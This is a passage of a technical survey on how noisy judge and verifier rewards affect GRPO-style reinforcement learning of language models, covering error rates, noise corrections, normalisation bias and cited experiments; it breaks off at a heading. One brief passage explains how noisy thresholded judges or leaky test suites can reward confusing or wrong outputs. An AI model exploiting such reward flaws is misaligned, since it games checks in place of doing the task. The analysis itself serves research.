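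Each score must also be a fresh draw. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations, with Claude Opus 4.6 judging the look of each slide. They justify the random judge with the argument above, although it holds only approximately for the standard GRPO they used. But their code also stored each score and reused it whenever an identical slide came up. This made the scores repeatable, but it also made the error in a single random draw persist for that slide. Long texts rarely recur word for word, so the harm is probably small at first. It would grow if the policy began producing the same few outputs repeatedly.

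### What the extra variance costs

If a single score has noise variance σ², the noise adds (σ²/m) · ‖s‖² to the variance of a rollout's contribution, where ‖s‖ is the length of s. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the corresponding result for a judge that answers yes or no. For such a judge, σ² is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the probability of a yes, so the noise is greatest for borderline responses.

The paper also covers a checklist, in which the reward is the average of K different yes-or-no questions. Its variance is

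(1/K²) · [ Σ μₖ(1 − μₖ) + 2 · Σ Cov(Jₖ, Jₗ) ]

where Jₖ is the judge's answer to question k and the second sum runs over all pairs of questions. Adding questions helps much less when the errors go together, as they might if the judge answers the whole list in one call. With ten questions of equal variance and a correlation of 0.3 between any two errors, the average is only as precise as 2.7 independent answers.

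A batch of n rollouts divides the variance of the gradient estimate by n. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same 1/n rate for the rollouts of one prompt in standard GRPO, under a mild condition on how much a single rollout can change the estimate. A larger batch can therefore compensate for noisy scores. Let V be the variance of the noise-free scores among rollouts for one prompt. If the length of s is roughly unrelated to the reward, the number of rollouts needed for the same precision grows by the factor

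1 + σ² / (m · V)

With one score per response, this factor is 1 divided by the intraclass correlation, provided the correlation is measured on rollouts for a single prompt. Yagubyan's pooled figures for two small judges, a variance of 0.36 within responses and 0.44 between them, would give a factor of 1.8. Averaging four scores per response would lower it to 1.2. If the standard deviation between rollouts were half that between those benchmark responses, the factor would be 4.3 with one score and 1.8 with four. Anyone who can't enlarge the batch can lower the learning rate and take more steps, which spreads the averaging over time and uses about the same number of rollouts.

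The factor is 2 when σ² equals V and keeps rising smoothly as σ² grows. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam warn that learning becomes unreliable beyond that point, but there is no abrupt change there. Their remedy was to combine six reward components, of which only three varied between calls, each with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The weighted average has a noise standard deviation of about 0.03. Part of this reduction is dilution, because the three noisy components carry half the total weight, so a difference in quality that only they detect also counts half as much.

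The guarantee concerns the average step, so individual runs can still produce different policies. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues compare the fluctuations from a finite group of rollouts to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The typical size of these fluctuations is proportional to 1/√G, where G is the number of rollouts per prompt, and noisy rewards make them larger. The analogy suggests that zero-mean noise could do lasting damage. A few unlucky scores might make a rare correct solution so improbable that the policy stops sampling it, and training then can't reinforce it.

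### Verdicts that flip

Now let the reward be a verdict of 1 or 0 from an imperfect verifier. It accepts a wrong answer with probability FPR, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability FNR, the false-negative rate. If r* is the correct verdict, the average reward is

E[ r | r* ] = FPR + J · r*,  where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Subtracting a baseline removes the constant FPR and leaves the true reward multiplied by Youden's index (J = 1 − FPR − FNR), plus noise that averages to zero. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that Dr. GRPO's expected gradient is then exactly J times the gradient under correct verdicts. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7, so the expected gradient has the right direction and 70% of its correct size.

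The noise around this average also increases the number of rollouts needed. If half the rollouts are right, matching the relative precision of error-free verdicts takes about twice as many rollouts at these error rates, and about a hundred times as many at an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.5, where J is only 0.1. The number grows roughly as 1/J², because precision depends on the square of the signal.

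Averaging several verdicts on the same response reduces the noise but doesn't change J, while taking a majority vote can raise it. If each call independently has a 10% chance of error on both correct and incorrect responses, a majority vote of three calls errs 2.8% of the time, and J rises from 0.8 to 0.94. This works only if the verifier's errors vary from call to call.

### How the share of wrong answers changes

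Rad and colleagues turned this into a theory of whole training runs. They fix a prompt and treat the policy as choosing among a few recurring lines of reasoning, some right and some wrong. They also assume so many rollouts and such small steps that chance plays no part. Let p be the share of wrong answers. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong option, standard GRPO changes it at the rate

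dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, and GRPO divides by σ(p), the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The ratio J/σ(p) is the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong answers. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because the policy can learn from a comparison only if it produces both right and wrong answers, and again because the same change in the model's parameters moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1.

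Everything on the right apart from the minus sign and J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome:

- If J > 0, wrong answers die out.
- If J = 0, their share does not change systematically.
- If J < 0, they take over completely.

As long as the verifier is better than chance, its errors affect how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up, which the paper summarizes as "rate, not fate". The exception is a prompt that the policy never answers correctly, since p then stays at 1. With more than two lines of reasoning, the equation gains a positive factor that depends on how concentrated the policy is, but p still moves in the same direction. The correct solution that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones.

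The paper estimates that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but its equation implies a larger delay. According to the equation, if both error rates are 0.25, reducing wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with perfect verdicts, and reducing them to 1% takes about 4.9 times as long. When a policy is nearly always right, its correct rewards hardly vary, so GRPO divides by a very small number and amplifies whatever signal there is. False negatives keep the rewards varying, which removes this amplification, so the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time.

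### The code-generation experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped unit-test verdicts independently for each rollout, used groups of eight rollouts and set β to zero. They ran each condition five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

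| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The signs match the prediction. The experiment doesn't establish the claim about fate, since accuracy still differed between conditions when training stopped, and the authors say they are "agnostic about the exact asymptotic behavior".

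The last row also fits the theory badly. At J = −0.1 the equation's push is about seven times weaker than at J = 0.7, so the loss should have been under one point, but the model lost nearly everything. The paper suggests that failing models wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and scored zero. Those false negatives would have lowered J further. If that's right, a verifier slightly worse than chance is much more dangerous than the equation implies.

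In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this to the 1/t and 1/t² results, but those imply the opposite, since progress is eventually faster without false negatives. The standard deviation of the rewards explains the difference better. At 12.8% accuracy, a verifier that rejects most right answers and all wrong ones gives very few positive rewards. The rewards hardly vary, and because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, it magnifies the rare successes. By the equation, the initial push is about 2.3 times as strong as with the same J and only false positives. This advantage disappears at 50% accuracy and reverses above it.

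Other experiments conflict on which error is worse. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% accuracy on six benchmarks when the training verdicts were clean, 47.8% when they had 10% false negatives and 46.8% when they had 10% false positives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that false negatives did more damage to two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The equation would predict this if the models already solved most of their training problems, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure that this is the reason.

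The GSM8K study, designed to test "rate, not fate", increased the number of rollouts per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted, and the extra rollouts brought sharply diminishing returns. This is evidence that more compute can't simply replace a good verifier. It is weaker evidence against the theory, which predicts slower learning even with unlimited rollouts. More rollouts make each step less random, but making up for a small J takes more steps or larger ones.

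A more serious limitation is the assumption that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that real test suites accept the same wrong programs every time. Such a program gets the same reward as a correct one, so nothing in the update removes it, even if the verifier catches most other mistakes and its overall J is high.

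### Why a KL penalty changes the answer

El Mansouri and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that random flips make training converge to a strictly lower accuracy, however long it runs. Their analysis treats each round of training as finding the best policy for GRPO's normalised reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If a is the current accuracy on a prompt and a_ref the reference model's accuracy, the next round's accuracy is

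a_next = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − a_ref) / a_ref) · exp( −J / (β · σ) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. With perfect verdicts, J is 1 and σ² is a(1 − a). With flips, the variance becomes

σ² = J² · a(1 − a) + a · FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − a) · FPR(1 − FPR)

The last two terms make σ larger than J · √(a(1 − a)), so J/σ is smaller than with perfect verdicts. From any starting accuracy, the next round therefore reaches a lower accuracy than it would without the flips, and the process also settles at a lower accuracy. The policy still ends up better than the reference model as long as J is positive.

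The two results are compatible because they concern different objectives. Rad and colleagues get "rate, not fate" without a KL penalty (β = 0). When they add the penalty to their equation, its solution also settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the papers in the same way, and add that slower learning can reduce final performance when the training budget is fixed.

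The mechanism is easiest to see without GRPO's normalisation. Up to a constant, the objective with flipped verdicts is

J · a − β · KL = J · ( a − (β / J) · KL )

Flipping verdicts shrinks the reward but leaves the penalty unchanged. Multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't move its maximum, so training on flipped verdicts with penalty β has the same optimum as training on perfect verdicts with the larger penalty β/J.

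Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, so the odds of a right answer are 0.25, and β = 0.5. By the formula for the optimal policy, perfect verdicts multiply these odds by e^(1/0.5), or 7.39, which raises them to 1.85 and accuracy to 65%. With J = 0.7, the multiplier is e^(0.7/0.5), or 4.06, which raises the odds to only 1.01 and accuracy to 50%. Accuracy is 31% with J = 0.3 and stays at 20% with J = 0. Further training cannot recover the accuracy lost at J = 0.7, but lowering β to 0.35 can, because 0.7/0.35 equals 1/0.5.

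A β of 0.5 is far larger than the values in the training runs described so far. El Mansouri and colleagues used 0.01, and at that value the formula gives an optimum above 99.9% for this prompt even when J is 0.1. Real networks can't reweight responses as freely as the formula assumes, but the penalty is unlikely to explain much of the accuracy loss from noise, which reached 30.7 points in the worst case. Training for a fixed ten epochs and updating without the usual clipping of large policy changes are more plausible causes.

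The penalty matters more when differences in reward are small compared with β. Suppose a judge gives two answers scores that differ by 0.05, and β is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by 3.5. If the judge's errors shrink the difference by 30%, the multiplier is 2.4.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a linear formula undoes the compression:

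r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

This is the general form of Wang and colleagues' surrogate reward. It magnifies the noise along with the signal, so its noise variance is FNR(1 − FNR)/J² for right answers and FPR(1 − FPR)/J² for wrong ones. At J = 0.1, dividing by J² makes the variance 100 times larger.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models as a "backward" correction. Its "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It reweights the rollouts so that the average update has the same direction as it would with clean rewards, but it doesn't restore the update's length. For example, it can give an accepted answer a weight of FNR and a rejected one a weight of FNR − 1. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the weights then average 0 for right answers and −0.7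 for wrong ones. The false-positive rate affects only the size of this gap.

In plain REINFORCE, however, these weights amount to subtracting a baseline of 1 − FNR from the reward. When error rates are constant, the uncorrected gradient already points in the right direction on average, so any benefit must come from lower variance or from the details of GRPO. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward correction converged faster and was more stable under heavy noise.

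The false-negative rate is estimated during training. A rule-based checker may mark 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3, so a small language model rechecks some of the rejected answers, about a tenth of them according to Gupta and Joshi. If the checker accepts 45 of 100 answers, and the rechecks imply that 5 of the 55 rejected ones were right, then it rejected about 5 of 50 right answers, a rate of 10%. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule-based reward with real verifiers. When the injected false negatives depended on the answer's format, the gain was larger, from 20.4 to 31.2.

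El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both rates before training. They set aside 20% of the dataset, spoil half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or inserting bugs, and count how often the reward model misjudges the correct and the spoiled solutions. For GSM8K, this leaves 747 of each. By their bound, that is enough to estimate J to within 0.11 with 95% confidence. The method assumes that the reward model misses these artificial mistakes as often as the policy's own, which may not be true.

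They then trained two small models with Dr. GRPO, using GSM8K for mathematics and the APPS dataset for code:

| Reward model | J | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
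| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.24 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gains are 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. The corrected run also did better in all sixteen additional Dr. GRPO comparisons with artificially flipped verdicts. So the correction probably does improve results, though it is less clear that it does so by removing noise.

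Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the shift by FPR. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction therefore only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Leaving the rewards uncorrected, raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/J and lowering β to J · β would produce the same update. A comparison with uncorrected training at those settings would show whether the correction offers more than better tuning, but the paper doesn't report one. The results with real reward models make this comparison more important, because those models' errors are persistent, and a constant multiplier scales the advantages of wrongly accepted and correct answers alike.

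Standard GRPO needs a different approach because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any constant multiplier. El Mansouri and colleagues divide the corrected rewards by an estimate of the standard deviation that perfect verdicts would have had. They get this estimate by subtracting the expected noise variance from the observed variance. With only five rollouts per prompt, the difference is erratic and sometimes negative, in which case the code substitutes a small positive number. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one mathematics reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other.

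These tests also give an accidental indication of how much scores vary by chance. One variant corrected the rewards but divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which, as the paper explains, yields the same advantages as no correction at all. Yet with one reward model, this variant scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for ordinary GRPO. The paper takes the drop as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm. Random variation between runs is a more likely explanation, because the tests used a single fixed seed. A chance difference of 3.7 points would be more than half of the largest gain in the table.

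Both corrections also assume fixed error rates. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer checkers, calls this picture incomplete because real verifier errors are systematic. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, when the wrong reference answers were taken from the model's own mistakes.

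## When does the training algorithm turn noise into bias?

Noise that averages to zero leaves the average update unchanged only if every step between the score and the update is linear in the reward. For a nonlinear function f, the average of f(q + ε) generally differs from f(q). When the noise is small, the difference is approximately

E[ f(q + ε) ] − f(q) ≈ ½ · f″(q) · σ²

where f″ is the curvature of f and σ² is the variance of the noise. This shift is a bias, so it doesn't shrink when the batch contains more rollouts. It does shrink if the code averages m reward samples before it applies f, since that replaces σ² with σ²/m. Averaging m values of f afterwards leaves the bias as it was.

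### Thresholds and votes

Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 10, and the training code gives a reward of 1 for a score of at least 7 and 0 otherwise. If the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a response whose noise-free score is q gets an average reward of Φ((q − 7)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.6, close to what Yagubyan measured for two small judges, a response with q = 6.9 passes 43% of the time and one with q = 7.1 passes 57% of the time. The noise helps somewhat here, because without it the reward would jump from 0 to 1 between these two responses, and a 6.9 would get the same reward as a 2.

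Training can turn noise into bias when some responses get noisier scores than others. Suppose a plain response and a confusing one are both worth 6, and a response needs a score of 7 to pass. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 for the plain response and 1 for the confusing one, the plain response passes about once in 2,300 attempts and the confusing one passes 16% of the time. The noise changes with each scoring, but confusing responses consistently earn more reward, so training makes the policy more confusing even though the judge's scores for both responses are correct on average.

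A majority vote is a threshold on the share of yes verdicts. Voting raised Youden's index in the earlier example because single calls were right 90% of the time. But if a judge accepts a persuasive wrong answer on 60% of calls, a majority of three calls accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 calls accepts it 85% of the time. The mean of 25 verdicts would stay near 0.6. The minimum of several reward models' scores is also nonlinear, and noise in the scores lowers that minimum on average.

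### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, which the noise also affects. In a group of two, any difference between the rewards, however small, produces advantages of +1 and −1. Suppose response A has a true reward of 0.5 and always receives 0.5. Response B has a true reward of 0.48 but receives 0.6 four times in five and 0 otherwise, so its error averages to zero. RLOO gives A an average advantage of +0.02. Standard GRPO gives B an advantage of +1 four times in five and −1 otherwise, which averages +0.6, and so moves the policy towards the worse response.

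Larger groups reduce this distortion if the errors are independent. No single error then has much effect on the standard deviation, so the division multiplies all of a prompt's advantages by nearly the same number. That number still differs between prompts. Here are two large groups whose scores both contain noise with a standard deviation of 1:

| | Varied responses | Similar responses |
|---|---|---|
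| Standard deviation of true rewards | 2 | 0.2 |
| Variance of computed rewards | 5 | 1.04 |
| Share of variance that is signal | 80% | 3.8% |
| Signal after normalisation | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Noise after normalisation | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Both groups' advantages have a standard deviation of 1, so the groups produce updates of about the same size, although the second group's advantages are almost entirely noise. Without division by the standard deviation, the noise would be equally large in both groups and the first group's signal would be ten times the second's. Averaging four scores per response would raise the signal's share in the second group to only 14%.

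Noise also changes the relative weight of prompts in training. With exact rewards, normalisation would give both groups a signal of 1, but with noisy rewards they get 0.89 and 0.20. Because all prompts share the same model parameters, training then leads to a different compromise between them.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the size of this shift follows from a formula. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, work out how much weight different algorithms give a prompt on which the policy has accuracy a. The weight multiplies the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers. It is a(1 − a) in Dr. GRPO and √(a(1 − a)) in standard GRPO. If a verifier flips 10% of verdicts at random, the weights in large groups become:

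| Accuracy on the prompt | Dr. GRPO, exact | Dr. GRPO, flips | GRPO, exact | GRPO, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.218 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Hard prompt relative to medium | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The flips multiply every weight by J = 0.8 in Dr. GRPO, but in standard GRPO they reduce the medium prompt's weight by a fifth and the hard prompt's by half. This shift away from hard prompts could matter in practice. When Decugis and colleagues trained models on 25,000 competitive programming problems, weights that peaked at accuracies between 30% and 50% worked best. Whether the shift does harm therefore depends on how much weight the hard prompts had before.

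Small groups have a similar effect even when every verdict is correct, because a few rollouts give only a noisy estimate of the policy's accuracy. With eight rollouts, standard GRPO's average weight is 0.117 instead of 0.218 at 5% accuracy, and 0.464 instead of 0.5 at 50%. Dr. GRPO's weights fall by one eighth in both cases, so their ratio is unchanged. The estimated weight also varies between groups. By the approximation Decugis and colleagues use, its standard deviation at 5% accuracy is about 0.16, nearly as large as the weight itself.

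### Tests of normalisation with noisy rewards

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each reward as a true utility plus noise, and conclude that normalisation does harm when rewards are noisy and close together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with eight rollouts each, using a reward model for quality. Some runs multiplied this score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group, either in its four-word sequences or in its meaning. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on two benchmarks. The table gives win rates in percent:

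| Reward | AlpacaEval, normalised | AlpacaEval, not normalised | Creative writing, normalised | Creative writing, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Removing the division improved five of the six results, by 3.5 to 7 points. The sixth fell by 0.9 points, on a benchmark where each result is uncertain by about 3 to 4 points. In mathematics, where the rewards were exact and either 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

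This pattern fits the explanation but isn't a clean test of it. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so most of the error here was probably persistent. Removing the division also changes the size of the updates and their strength relative to the KL penalty. A run with known amounts of added noise would separate these effects.

A theoretical result points the same way. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a lower bound on the variance of standard GRPO's gradient estimate for one prompt:

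variance ≥ (1/G) · (σ² / RV) · E‖s‖²

RV is the variance of the computed rewards among rollouts for that prompt, and s is again ∇ log π. They describe the bound as noise amplification that grows as 1/RV. However, RV includes the noise, so it equals V + σ², where V is the variance of the true rewards. The fraction σ²/RV is therefore the noise's share of the variance and can't exceed 1. In the worked example, this share is 0.20 for the varied group and 0.96 for the similar one. The bound is almost five times as high for the similar group, but it would hardly rise further if that group's true rewards became identical.

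The same paper bounds the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate by √G · √RV / σ. This bound is too loose for noisy prompts. If a group has no signal, RV equals σ² and the bound is √G, but the actual ratio is 0. The proof also works with V in place of RV, because the noise averages out of the expected gradient, and this gives a tighter bound. For groups of eight, the tighter bound is 5.7 for the varied responses and 0.57 for the similar ones. In large groups, normalisation can't change the signal-to-noise ratio for a single prompt, because it multiplies signal and noise by the same number, but it does change how much the noisy prompt counts in the batch.

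### Filters that let noise through

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Some training programs therefore discard such groups, but noise makes this filter less effective. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, and the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.1. Then 57% of such groups get mixed verdicts and pass the filter. If the verifier accepts only one of the eight, standard GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get. With continuous judge scores, exact ties almost never occur, so nearly every group passes the filter.

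*RAGEN-2* uses a stronger filter. It studies agents, which are models that take several actions in a row. Their reasoning can become generic when rewards barely differ and the KL and entropy terms dominate the update. The filter ranks prompts by RV and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the total RV. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation game.

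But noise raises RV just as real differences do. When Wang and colleagues made the outcomes of moves in FrozenLake increasingly random, the filter still helped at up to 50% randomness but not at 80% to 100%. If a judge is noisier on some prompts than on others, the filter would also favour the prompts the judge grades least reliably. Even without noise, a filter changes what training optimises. Wang and colleagues note that the gradient over the kept prompts is generally a biased estimate of the gradient over all prompts.

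The paper also suggests a simple check, dividing the standard deviation of RV across prompts by the mean RV. This ratio was above 1 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where filtering lowered the score by 5 points. A low ratio means all prompts look about equally informative, so the filter discards data almost at random. A high ratio is less conclusive because it could reflect differences in noise.

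### Errors that cancel within a group

If a judge adds the same amount c to every reward in a group, subtracting the group mean removes the error before any nonlinear step, as in the earlier example of a judge that scored every rollout 0.2 too high. The standard deviation doesn't change either, because it depends only on the differences between rewards. A shared additive error is therefore harmless in RLOO, Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO, whether c is fixed or drawn anew for each group. PPO's baseline comes from a separate model that can't predict a newly drawn c, so the error remains as extra noise.

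Shared errors that change the differences between rewards, such as inverted verdicts, do not cancel. A shared random influence can also sometimes widen these differences and sometimes narrow them. Dr. GRPO makes a larger update when the differences are wide, whereas standard GRPO rescales the differences in every group to the same size, which can bias what the policy learns.

### Why GRPO makes forecasts overconfident

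Bereket and Leskovec found such a bias in models that forecast random events. The model reads a question and states a probability p̂ that the answer is yes. Its reward is log p̂ if the answer turns out to be yes and log(1 − p̂) otherwise. The average reward is highest when p̂ equals the true probability p, so exact training would produce forecasts equal to p. The randomness comes from the outcome, not from grading error, and the code scores every forecast in a group against the same recorded outcome.

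The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. In place of a language model, it used a table that chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell's gene activity, and the answers came from laboratory data. Calibration error was measured by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency. Ranking quality was also measured, as the probability that a random yes case gets a higher forecast than a random no case.

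| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Ranking, synthetic | Ranking, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, standard GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy, which measures only whether a forecast is on the right side of 0.5, was 75% for all four algorithms, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence. Accuracy on the gene task was 67% or 68%.

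In further synthetic runs with ten updates per batch, the other algorithms' calibration error never exceeded 0.008, while GRPO's stayed at 0.239. These runs clipped large policy changes, some with a very tight limit. Clipping is also nonlinear, but it caused no noticeable bias here. In the gene experiment, the researchers evaluated the other three models when their validation reward was highest, and GRPO at the same point in training, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. The figure of 0.292 therefore shows the effect of continued GRPO training rather than the best model from that run.

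Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model gives a group of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. If the answer is yes, the reward for 0.8 is 0.13 higher than the reward for 0.7. If the answer is no, it is 0.41 lower. The average difference is 0.7 × 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.41 = −0.03, so 0.7 is the better forecast. Normalisation discards the sizes of these differences and gives the forecast with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The forecast of 0.8 gets +1 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4. By the same arithmetic, training would favour 0.9 over 0.8, and 0.99 over 0.9.

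For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive the expected advantage of a forecast. The true advantage is

p · (log p̂ − μ₁) + (1 − p) · (log(1 − p̂) − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the policy's average rewards after a yes and after a no. Subtracting the group mean without dividing gives this expression times (G − 1)/G, which leaves the best forecast unchanged. Standard GRPO gives approximately

p · (log p̂ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) · (log(1 − p̂) − μ₀) / σ₀

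where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the group's rewards after a yes and after a no. When the forecasts cluster around 0.9, log(1 − p̂) changes nine times as fast as log p̂, so σ₀ is about nine times σ₁. The term that penalises overconfidence therefore loses most of its weight. As the policy becomes more confident, σ₀/σ₁ rises further and the penalty counts for even less, which makes the policy more confident still.

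If the forecasts lie close together, this approximation simplifies, and the slope of the expected advantage with respect to p̂ becomes (2p − 1)/w, where w is the standard deviation of the forecasts. This slope doesn't depend on the current forecast. Whenever p is above 0.5, training therefore pushes the forecast up until it reaches the highest value available, as happened in the synthetic experiment. The slope is the same if the reward is the negative squared error of the forecast. Bereket and Leskovec simulated the advantages for that reward and found a similar distortion.

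Larger groups don't remove the bias, which appeared in simulations even with 1,000 forecasts per group. All forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the standard deviation used as the divisor always depends on whether the answer was yes or no. If each forecast were scored against its own independent outcome, the divisor would hardly vary in a large group and the bias would almost vanish. The experiments are therefore not evidence that independent judge noise causes overconfidence. They are more comparable to using a judge prompt whose criteria are drawn at random once per group, if some criteria spread the scores more widely than others.

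### Adding noise on purpose

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that noise can help when rewards take only a few values. Early in training, all answers to a hard question may be wrong and receive the same reward, in which case GRPO learns nothing from them. The method adds a small random number to each reward before normalisation, which breaks ties. The number is either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or normal with the same standard deviation, about 0.029.

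After 9,000 training steps, the normal version had these accuracies:

| Test | Algorithm | Without added noise | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GRPO | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| MATH | GRPO | 48.0% | 52.6% |
| Geometry3K | GRPO | 43.1% | 44.7% |
| GSM8K | Dr. GRPO | 86.1% | 87.7% |

The runs with noise reached the baseline's final accuracy after about 1,000 steps. Noise in a range of ±0.5 hurt performance, and ±0.01 helped only a little. When a reward model supplied continuous scores, noise made no visible difference, which fits the idea that the benefit comes from breaking ties.

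The paper proves that the added noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The proof covers the plain policy gradient, in which the reward is only a multiplier, but not the normalised advantages of standard GRPO. With noise of the recommended size, the average GRPO update still barely changes. In a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, this noise raises the typical standard deviation of the rewards by about 0.2%, compared with about 15% for noise with a range of ±0.5.

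In a tied group, normalisation enlarges the noise to full-sized advantages, but these are as likely to favour one response as another, so the average update is zero. The updates move the parameters at random, and by a result in *RAGEN-2*, the squared distance they cover grows in proportion to the number of steps. This may help exploration, but it carries no information about which answers were nearly right. Wei and colleagues suggest that the noise gives varied rewards to answers that partly meet the criteria, but this happens only by chance because the noise is independent of the answer. Noise can reveal a near miss only if it enters the judge's score before the threshold is applied.

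A second proof, about training speed, does not establish that noise makes training faster. The paper starts from a known lower bound on training time, which falls as the variance of the reward rises. It then adds the noise variance to the reward variance, which lowers the bound. A smaller lower bound permits faster training but doesn't guarantee it. The original bound also concerns differences in reward between responses, and fresh noise creates no lasting differences between them. The paper's upper bound on training time does not include the noise variance.

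The measured gains are therefore better supported than the explanation for them. Tie-breaking alone doesn't explain why the size of the noise matters, because normalisation turns ±0.01 and ±0.05 into practically the same advantages in a tied group. Adding the noise only to tied groups in one run and only to mixed groups in another would show which groups the gain comes from.

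## What happened when noise was added to real training runs?

The noise that *ReDit* adds on purpose is tiny, but other experiments corrupted rewards much more heavily. The losses measured in two papers from 2026 conflict less than their opposite-sounding conclusions suggest, because the experiments corrupted different things at very different rates. Plesner and colleagues found that a model learned to program almost as well as with clean rewards when the training code inverted the test results for a fifth of its groups. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answer keys lowered a mathematics model's accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

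### Inverted test results

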